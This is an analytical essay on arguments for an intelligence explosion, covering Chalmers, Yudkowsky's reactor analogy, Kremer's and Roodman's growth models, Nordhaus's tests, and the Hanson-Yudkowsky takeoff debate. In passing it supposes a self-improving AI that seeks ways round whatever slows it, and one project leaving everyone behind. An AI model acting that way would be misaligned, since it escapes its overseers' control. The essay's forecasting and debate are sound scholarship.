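Some people doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so he restates the argument for them with two capacities, G and H. G is any ability that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with more of that ability, and his candidate is programming skill. H is any ability that people care about and that rises with G, such as some kind of reasoning. If systems keep using G to build systems with more G, G explodes and so does H. This version makes it clearer that the level of G is what matters. A civilisation could have superb medicine and transport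 without being any closer to the threshold, because neither gives it better designers. The restatement also shows that the argument could fail if a machine kept improving at programming but not at science or at making peace.

Chalmers qualifies all three premises with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. Examples could include a war or a decision by people or machines not to continue. He considers lack of motivation and deliberate prevention the most likely obstacles. When he raised the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. The level of technology therefore determines what people and machines can do next, but they still have to choose to do it.

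In this argument, pace supports only the claims about timing. Chalmers expects AI+ soon after AI because computing products always become obsolete quickly. He expects AI++ soon after that because the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Steady progress would be enough for the first claim, and the existing difference in speed between hardware and brains for the second, so neither requires progress to accelerate beforehand.

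### Thinking better and thinking faster

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, and traces the argument for a speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this argument, human-level machines take over processor design, and each doubling of speed takes two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total time approaches four years, when speed in the model becomes infinite, even though no machine has to be more intelligent than the first.

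It is unclear how much speed alone would achieve. Vinge called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought a better mind would make a more profound difference than a faster one. Still, a fast human-level researcher would be much more useful than a fast dog, and the feedback loop needs only someone who can do the design work.

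Chalmers considers an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion logically independent but especially powerful together. In his example, machines take two years of their own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Intelligence then takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold. This would take 98 years at constant speed, but takes just under four years if speed doubles each generation. The last machine would have to run about 560 trillion times as fast as the first, and physical limits, which Chalmers acknowledges, would surely stop the process before then.

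The proportionality thesis therefore does not by itself imply rapid change. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce ordinary exponential growth, and how quickly that growth transforms the world depends on the size of the gains and the generation time (the time from one system to its successor).

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, makes a similar point to argue against the singularity, which it calls "basically a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence". It notes that a savings account paying 1% grows exponentially but never produces a wealth explosion. This is a good example of why feedback doesn't guarantee speed. The best precedent the post offers for much faster growth is Moore's law, at about 60% a year. That precedent is less convincing because people did the designing in those decades, and the intelligence argument is about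 what happens when machines take over that work.

### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky's test for an intelligence explosion is whether each improvement triggers more than one further improvement. He explains it using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile led to. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

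Every layer of bricks raised k, because a neutron was then more likely to strike a uranium atom before it escaped. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57, so before completing layer 57 his team inserted rods that absorbed neutrons. On 2 December they pulled one rod out in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. After Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, as he had said it would. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

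Fermi understood the physics of the pile, so he knew that the reaction would eventually keep growing instead of levelling off. Anyone who watched only the instruments would have seen several modest rises, each of which levelled off, and might well have expected another. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue against simply extending a graph. It also helps to separate level from pace, since the pile would have needed the same number of layers whether the team laid them in a week or in a year.

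After that point, the speed of the reaction depended on how soon the neutrons emerged. In this pile k was only 1.0006, and about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. The reaction needed these late neutrons to sustain itself, so it could grow only slowly. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. In a reactor, and perhaps in AI research too, whether a chain reaction sustains itself is a separate question from how quickly it grows.

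Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, and uses k only to lay out three possibilities for AI:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Improvements become too hard to find, and AI that works on itself soon gets very little back.
- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress.
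- With k well above 1 and quick returns, there is an "intelligence explosion". An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories, and pulls away from everything else.

A machine that improves itself only once fails the test. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a self-optimising compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions and can process its own code. It makes itself faster once but cannot improve itself further, like an investor who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest.

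The comparison specifies what would have to be true but gives no way to test it. Fermi could calculate k before his team laid the critical layer, but Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to do the same for AI. The value of k could also change. An AI system that starts above 1 might fall below it once the easier improvements have been made. Or k might rise, because, as Yudkowsky points out, an intelligent system may look for ways round whatever is slowing it down, unlike a pile of bricks, which will not try to push the rod back out.

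### Whether there is a sharp threshold

The threshold at which intelligence begins to improve itself is hard to date, because AI systems were helping to build their successors before they could do the whole job. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI companies that already used AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, although the systems of early 2025 struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks. Vinge had expected something like this. He thought that superhuman intelligence would very likely be easier to reach through better networks and interfaces, which extend the abilities people already have, than through AI alone.

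This counts against the simplest form of the argument. If technology that helps improve intelligence were enough to cause an explosion, the explosion should have begun with the first useful programming tools.

The reply is that the feedback loop can close gradually. If no sharp line separates AI+ from lesser systems, Chalmers allows the series to begin with any AI+ more intelligent than its creator. He adds that it could in principle begin well below human level, with a system that is unimpressive overall but can build a better one. Vinge likewise described a soft takeoff lasting years, in which even the beginning and the end might be "a matter of debate".

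A gradual process could still cross a threshold. Suppose people make one improvement to AI, and each improvement leads, through the AI's own work, to k more of the same size. The first improvement and all those that follow from it add up to 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. Human researchers would get more and more from each idea as machines took over more of the work, but as long as k stayed below 1, every chain of improvements would eventually die out and people would have to start another. If k rose above 1, the chains would continue without people having to start new ones.

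That is a real threshold, but it could pass unnoticed. Over a hundred generations, the number of new improvements per generation falls by about 10% if k is 0.999 and rises by about 10% if k is 1.001. The threshold also need not coincide with human-level intelligence. It could come earlier, if machines became very good at AI research while remaining poor at other things, or later, if human-level machines found further improvements too difficult.

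Accepting that the loop closes gradually weakens the argument somewhat. Progress in AI should then speed up before machines take over the research, so recent growth data would include part of the effect and could no longer be dismissed as describing a purely human world. The two accounts would also be harder to tell apart from a growth curve, because both would predict gradual acceleration, though they would still differ on its source. If intelligence feedback is responsible, the acceleration should depend on how much of the design work machines can do and how well they do it, and cheaper computing that changed neither should not be enough to produce it.

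## Growth economics: feedback through the number of researchers

Technology can also speed up its own progress by supporting more people, who have more ideas even if they are no cleverer than their ancestors. Growth economists developed this third account to explain why, for much of history, the human population seems to have grown faster as it got larger.

### Kremer's model

The best-known version comes from the economist Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

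Write P for population and A, as before, for the level of technology. The hyperbola then follows in four steps:

1. Output is AP^α. Land is fixed and α is below 1, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is A/P^(1−α).
2. Whenever income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until income falls back to it. A/P^(1−α) therefore stays constant, and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
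3. Each person adds the same percentage to technology, so the growth rate of technology is gP, where g is research productivity per person.
4. The growth rate of population is therefore gP/(1−α), which means that dP/dt = cP², with c = g/(1−α).

This is hyperbolic growth. A population that starts at P₀ reaches infinity after 1/(cP₀) years.

The second step is Thomas Malthus's theory. As *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) describes it, better technology before the industrial era raised incomes only temporarily and eventually produced a larger but not much richer population.

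### How Kremer tested it

Kremer compared the size of the world population with its growth rate in 37 periods since one million BC. Growth rose from about 0.0003% a year in the first period to 2% in the 1960s. If the model is right, the growth rate should be proportional to population, and it roughly is. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. With that figure and the 1960 population of three billion, the model's population becomes infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date of 2026.

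Kremer's second test used the regions in the table, which lost contact with one another when seas rose at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
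| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

By 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But there are only five regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. His model also predicted a population density for the Americas that was less than a sixth of the figure in the table.

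Kremer also considered a rival explanation, that technology speeds itself up and the number of people makes no difference. If land accounts for about a third of output, population in his model rises with the cube of technology (A), so dA/dt is proportional to A⁴. A model without people could assume dA/dt = kA⁴ and produce the same curve through most of history.

The two models make different predictions once population stops following technology. In the rival model, each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't rise anything like eightfold. Kremer acknowledges that technology might have sped itself up until recently and then stopped, but he finds it simpler to assume that research requires researchers. I think the postwar record is his best evidence against a general law of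 accelerating technology, though it doesn't address Kurzweil's narrower claim about computing.

### Why the curve broke

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's line would have given growth of about 4% a year for 2020's population of nearly eight billion.

Families had stopped having more children as their incomes rose, a change economists call the demographic transition. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising a child, and that more educated parents tend to have fewer children. In his fuller model, population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster and income per person rises. Past a certain income, birth rates fall.

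The acceleration therefore ended because one link in the feedback loop broke, even though technology kept improving. Average income in rich countries has since grown at a fairly steady rate. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth that followed by whether extra output led to more labour. For most of the past 10,000 years it did, along with more capital and better technology. After the demographic transition, extra output no longer led to more labour. If AI could do the work of human researchers, companies could again turn output into more researchers, this time by buying computers and running more copies of the AI.

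The mathematics is close to Kremer's. Suppose that the number of machine researchers, R, rises in proportion to output, and output rises in proportion to technology, A. Kremer's research rule, dA/dt = gRA, then makes the rate of progress proportional to A², so technology grows hyperbolically. Whether growth stays hyperbolic if ideas become harder to find depends on the exact form of the research rule. Machines no more intelligent than the people they replace could produce this growth if there were a very large number of them.

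Roodman gives an example of an economy that invests its output in all of its inputs. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Output is then 36, and a generation later it would be 1,764. If technology stayed fixed, or improved at a rate that output could not affect, growth would not run away like this.

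In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied growth theory to AI, treating it as a continuation of earlier automation. In their framework, growth can become explosive if AI takes over the production of both goods and ideas. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, and judges it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100.

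### Roodman's projection

Roodman, also writing for Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He included random shocks, so that a plague or a burst of invention could alter later growth. In his simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but adds that this doesn't count for much.

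The range accounts for random events and imprecise estimates, but it assumes the model has the right form, and the model fits two important periods poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even after he added the earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

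The recent miss makes a large difference to the predicted date of the explosion. In Roodman's model, the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55. If we ignore the random shocks, an explosion 28 years after 2019 implies that output was already growing by about 6.5% a year then. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7% a year. At that starting rate, the same exponent gives an explosion nearer 2070.

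Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and a growing economy can use up the resources it depends on. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could rise or fall sharply. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion.

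### Are the ancient data good enough?

The surviving evidence from ancient times cannot support a precise prediction of when growth would become infinite. *1960*, a popular Slate Star Codex essay on the broken trend, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

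Whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on which estimates are used. Kremer's main source gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. On its figures, growth sped up from 0.037% a year between those dates to 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. The demographer John Durand gives a range for AD 1 with a midpoint of 300 million. If we keep the 4 million for 10,000 BC but use Durand's figures for AD 1 and 1500, growth slowed from 0.043% a year to 0.035%.

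Estimates of ancient output are no better. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, took his population figures from Kremer and, in one version, estimated early incomes from population growth. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that another standard source, economic historian Angus Maddison's series, draws heavily on the same population atlas for the years before 1500. Agreement between such series is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

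Garfinkel concludes that the growth rate clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long hyperbola. Hanson proposed a related view in 2000, that growth over history has been a series of separate exponentials, each faster than the last. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, also finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, and began growing hyperbolically only around 1700.

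In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but he thought that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 very badly, despite having more adjustable parameters. He added that discarding the unreliable centuries removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as evidence for it. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output. A growth rate that rises more slowly than output still leads to a singularity in the model. Roodman still thought it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

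I agree with Garfinkel about the ancient data. His view weakens any date that comes from extending the long-run curve, including Roodman's 2047. It weakens the argument about AI much less, because that argument requires only that output can buy researchers and that more researchers produce enough new ideas to keep growth rising. An economy could meet those conditions in the twenty-first century even if no earlier economy did.

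### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked in modern data for signs of explosive growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but overall economic growth did not speed up. He argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs such as labour, energy and materials, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. Producers can keep switching to the input that is becoming cheaper if the elasticity is above 1, but they go on needing the other inputs if it is below 1.

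Suppose an economy starts with one unit of information, one unit of everything else and one unit of output, with equal weight on the two inputs. Information then increases a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 2, output rises to about 30 and keeps rising as information grows. If it is one half, output rises only to 1.98, and no amount of information could take it past 2.

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. In 89 categories of US spending from 1929 to 2012, the share spent on these goods generally fell, so rapid progress in them contributed less and less to overall growth. He notes that even a shift towards these goods could not have produced a true singularity, because unbounded growth requires substitution in production.

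Other tests concern production. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary posted on an online forum, says that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should also rise towards 100%, since machines would do almost all the work. According to the summary, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

These are good tests of whether an explosion is already under way, but I doubt that they could give much warning of one caused by AI. They measure how well computers could replace people in the past, and that would change if AI learned to do the remaining work. Nordhaus himself writes that productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do anything that people can.

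### Weak links

Jones thinks that even very capable AI would speed up growth only gradually. He points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, a kind of task Jones calls a "weak link". Aghion and his co-authors had made a similar argument from economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which the sectors that improve slowly come to hold back growth in the whole economy.

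Most of the gain comes when machines take over the last tasks. If the elasticity is again one half and people do the remaining tasks exactly as before, machines that do half the tasks in unlimited quantity can at most double output. At 90% of tasks the limit is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks would raise these limits, but output would stay finite until machines did everything.

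Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure the effect. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines continued to improve, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because firms used them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

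Jones and Tonetti then projected two futures in which automation produces ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Growth speeds up in both cases, so weak links delay an explosion without ruling one out. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the results depend heavily on the assumed speed of automation.

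Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) mainly disputes that assumption. The paper's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Past rates may indeed be a poor guide, since engineers used to build a new machine for each task, whereas an AI system that can learn many kinds of work might take over many tasks at once. But this helps only if the system can also do the awkward tasks, including physical work, and a few tasks it can't do would be enough to keep growth finite.

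In a different reply, *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) considers growth in national income mostly a distraction, because it can stay slow while broad sectors change radically and living standards rise a lot. It is also a poor guide to progress in AI research, which is a small part of the economy and may have weak links of its own, such as the supply of computing power. AI systems could in principle become much better at designing their successors while weak links elsewhere kept national income growing at close to its old rate.

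## Do past transitions show what the next one will be like?

Kremer and Roodman treated the growth of the world economy as one accelerating curve. Robin Hanson reads much the same data as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them, and he uses the size of past jumps to estimate the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers past jumps a poor guide because AI would change what causes progress as well as how fast it goes. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 blog posts in which they argued about this. "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

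### Growth as a series of modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from DeLong's estimates of world output. He replaced the oldest figures using genetic evidence that about 10,000 human ancestors were alive two million years ago. He then searched the resulting 54 data points for *growth modes*, periods in which the economy's doubling time stays constant.

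He fitted two models. One adds four exponentials, so that each dominates in turn. Three have a clear economic meaning, but the other, which doubles every 58 years and takes over in 1730, seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. His preferred model has three exponentials and an extra number for each transition that sets how gradual it was. In this model, farming replaced foraging abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for land and labour, while industry took over gradually, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other.

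| | Three modes with adjustable transitions (preferred) | Four modes added together |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging doubles every | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unexplained mode doubles every | (none) | 58 years |
| Industry doubles every | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Average error | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, predicted from data up to 1900 (actual: 37-fold) | 22-fold | 35-fold |
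| Next mode doubles every | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This favours separate modes over one smooth acceleration, but less strongly than it seems to, because a hyperbola has far fewer adjustable parameters than a model with separate modes. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complains that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, did not address quality of fit systematically.

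The last row assumes that the next jump in the growth rate will resemble earlier ones. Hanson calls the preferred model's forecast "remarkably precise", but the other model's forecast is not precise, even though that model fits almost as well and did better on his own test with data up to 1900. Both forecasts count the start of foraging as a jump from an earlier growth mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Hanson admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

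His best-known forecast comes from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He writes that farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next jump is similar, he writes, an economy that doubles every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time that his earlier model gives for industry once the transition is complete.

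That 6.3-year figure now looks doubtful. The preferred model implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years after 2000, with later doublings faster still, but the first doubling took about 19 years.

Hanson is less confident about when the next mode will arrive. By his count, output doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the transition would come around 2075. He expects it to be quick, because each earlier transition took less time than the old economy took to double. If the next one is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

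Hanson doubts that an improvement in a single industry could do this. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of US output, so even a technology that made it almost free would change the total only modestly. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. His candidate is the emulated brain, because people could copy one in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child.

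Hanson works with growth rates, but he suggests that a jump to a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Because growth within each mode is steady, the pace beforehand may give no sign that a jump is near. He also writes that his forecast depends only on machines becoming able to do most important mental tasks as well as people, not on how fast machine intelligence improves. Kurzweil, by contrast, describes a smooth acceleration. In 2008 Hanson saw little sign in the data since 1950 that growth was speeding up.

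### Moore's law and the constant brain

Yudkowsky replied in a post, "The Weak Inside View". Forecasters take an *outside view* when they set aside the details of a case and assume it will turn out like similar past cases. Yudkowsky accepts this for routine projects, where people are usually too optimistic about their own plans. He also accepts that engineers can plot the first moon rocket's course in advance, because they understand every part precisely. For something new whose causes have changed and whose parts nobody can predict so exactly, he recommends reasoning about the causes and drawing loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side.

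Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law. Human engineers design the chips, so the time between doublings presumably depends in part on how fast engineers think, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout the period the historical graph covers. Kurzweil extends that graph past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the power of a human brain, which assumes that the doubling time would stay the same after something much faster replaced the engineers. Yudkowsky doesn't object to someone in 2008 extending the graph to 2015, because human engineers would still be doing the work.

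Suppose that a doubling takes two years and depends only on engineers' thinking. Minds that thought a million times as fast would need about a minute. Chip companies also need experiments and factories, which don't speed up just because the designers do. Yudkowsky says only that progress should be faster, and that computing might quickly reach the limits of physics and then stop improving. He would be "downright indignant" if these faster minds made slower progress than human engineers.

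This is a convincing objection to extending Moore's law unchanged into a world of superintelligence, but it is less useful for estimating how much faster progress would be, because brains were the only part of the process that stayed constant. Chip companies hired more engineers over the decades and gave them better computers, yet the doubling time did not shrink in proportion. If each doubling was harder than the last, part of any gain in thinking speed would be needed just to maintain the pace. A millionfold gain would surely raise the pace, but a 10% gain might not.

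Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's use of one forecast, that the economy would double every month, for every possible innovation. He could believe that a hypothetical series of drugs, each adding five points to people's IQ, would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years. But he saw no reason why the economy should be limited to doubling once a month if an AI could rewrite its own code and think at the speed of transistors.

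Hanson answered that he had never claimed the growth rate would be the same whichever innovation came next. His estimate covered all the possible innovations together, when nobody knew which would come next. That defends the estimate, but it also means that someone who knows the next innovation is self-improving AI should not simply adopt his number. Hanson also put the chance that the old pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

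### Whose abstractions have passed a test?

Hanson rejected the idea that his method was shallow and Yudkowsky's deep. He argued that everyone who thinks about a new thing has to ignore most of its details. Someone judging whether a hammer is easy to carry needs to know only its size and weight, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall cares about its texture and colour, and neither description is deeper than the other. Thousands of economists had spent decades checking which features matter for growth, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence were largely his own, and few other researchers had used them or tested them on past events.

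Yudkowsky replied that someone can predict hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who has never seen a poisoning can make the same prediction from the way one of hemlock's ingredients interferes with the junction between nerve and muscle. The chemist's method still works for a new compound, provided its parts are familiar. Yudkowsky added that calling farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" comes close to assuming the conclusion, since somebody first has to decide that they are alike in the ways that matter.

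Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory in June 2008, five months before this exchange, by deriving predictions about history from it, which Yudkowsky had not thought of doing. The theory separates the process that designs things from the things it designs. Natural selection designs cats, but a better cat does not make natural selection work better. People have invented a great deal of technology without redesigning the brain that invents it. Occasionally an invention does improve the designer. Yudkowsky's standard example is sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution searches for improvements. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would remove the separation.

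Hanson reasoned that if changes to the designer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection itself and with human culture, and smaller jumps with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this pattern. Of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals, perhaps two were among the changes expected to bring smaller jumps, and none were among those expected to bring the largest. The three most recent jumps, to humans, farming and industry, were all of similar size, although the theory seemed to imply that the jump to humans should be much larger than the other two.

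Yudkowsky thought this read too much into his theory, and denied that population or output measures how well a design process works. A new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better will displace the old wolves, but the same number of rabbits may support fewer wolves than before. The population would then fall even though the design had improved. He also argued that changes to the designer are so rare that ordinary inventions would account for most of history anyway.

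Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if past ones had not visibly done so. The wolves show how the record could hide an effect, but the record can't support a theory that would fit almost any record. Yudkowsky answered that he needed much less precision than Hanson because he only wanted to know whether growth would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth transition. Even that requires some evidence about how much a better designer improves the next one. Hanson's evidence is limited too. Economists have tested their ideas about growth many times, but only within the industrial era, and his forecast of the next era rests on two or three jumps.

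### Farming, industry and apes

Farming and industry raised the growth rate enormously without any known change in human brains. Hanson thinks farming began when people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Writing appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. For industry, he guesses that the important change was the growth of networks of specialists who shared what they knew, which required a large and dense economy. As weak evidence, he notes in his paper on growth modes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The world economy took about a century to double in 1750, but later it also doubled every 15 years.

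Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed the major innovations. He then explained it as a change in population size. Farming supported about a hundred times as many people as foraging, though they ate worse. Their surplus crops fed governments and cities, and specialists in the cities invented writing. His explanation is close to Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas.

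That is a substantial concession, because if more people and better communication can multiply the growth rate by 60 or more, then something other than better brains can transform growth. But these two cases cannot show how much difference better brains would make, since brains stayed the same in both.

The transition from other apes to humans did involve a change in brains, and Yudkowsky relies on it heavily. The chimpanzee and human lines separated only a few million years ago, and he says they still share 95% of their genetic material. In a dialogue he wrote for the debate, a sceptic watching the first humans predicts that chimpanzees will be 95% as good at trading ideas, but they turned out to be far worse than that. Yudkowsky suggests that one improvement led to another. Apes that were good at predicting each other might have become better at understanding themselves, which might have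 helped language to develop. Language would have made politics possible, and politics would have rewarded cleverness. He says he can't speak with authority on any of this.

Like the Singularity Institute, he concludes from this that a modest change in design can matter enormously. Natural selection also seems to have produced the human brain without needing exponentially more time for each improvement. If the same is true of AI, small design gains near the human level could matter a great deal.

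A rival explanation is that human achievements come mostly from culture. Yudkowsky himself points out that a cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge dies with it. People teach each other, so each generation can start with what the last one knew. On this view, evolution made one decisive change by producing an ape that could learn from others reliably enough for knowledge to build up faster than it was lost. The enormous difference in results came later, over thousands of generations. A human who grew up without any of that knowledge might not seem much more capable than a chimpanzee.

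The timing supports this explanation. People with essentially modern brains lived by foraging for at least 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so the brain alone did not produce rapid growth. The small, isolated population of Tasmania in Kremer's comparison had the same kind of brain as everyone else but much simpler tools. Yet culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees do not become engineers when they live among people. "Try telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment", Yudkowsky writes, "and see how far you get." Rapid growth required both the change in brains and the long accumulation of culture that followed. We can't tell from a single case how much another change in brains would add.

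The two explanations have different implications for AI. If the decisive step was to begin accumulating knowledge, humans have already taken it, and a slightly better mind might not have another step that large to take. Such a mind would still have to work with existing knowledge and wait for the results of experiments. But machines might be much better than people at passing knowledge on. Hanson points out in his *Spectrum* article that an emulation's owner could train it once and then copy it, so education would cost no more than a software update. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that his view of intelligence could change if he saw evidence of important structural differences between human and other primate brains, or examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

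### One project or the whole economy

Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10%. Both expected machine intelligence to have enormous effects, but Hanson expected many competing firms and countries to share in the growth, while Yudkowsky thought one project might leave everybody else behind.

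Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They had a clear plan for improving their own tools and were years ahead of almost everyone, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks even a glimpse of modern software would not have helped them much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small discoveries by a large community of builders and users.

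Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". A mouse lets an engineer work a little faster, but the engineer still has the same brain. An AI that improved its own design would do all its later work with the improved design. He thought competitors differ in how quickly they can make their output part of themselves, and that this difference explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

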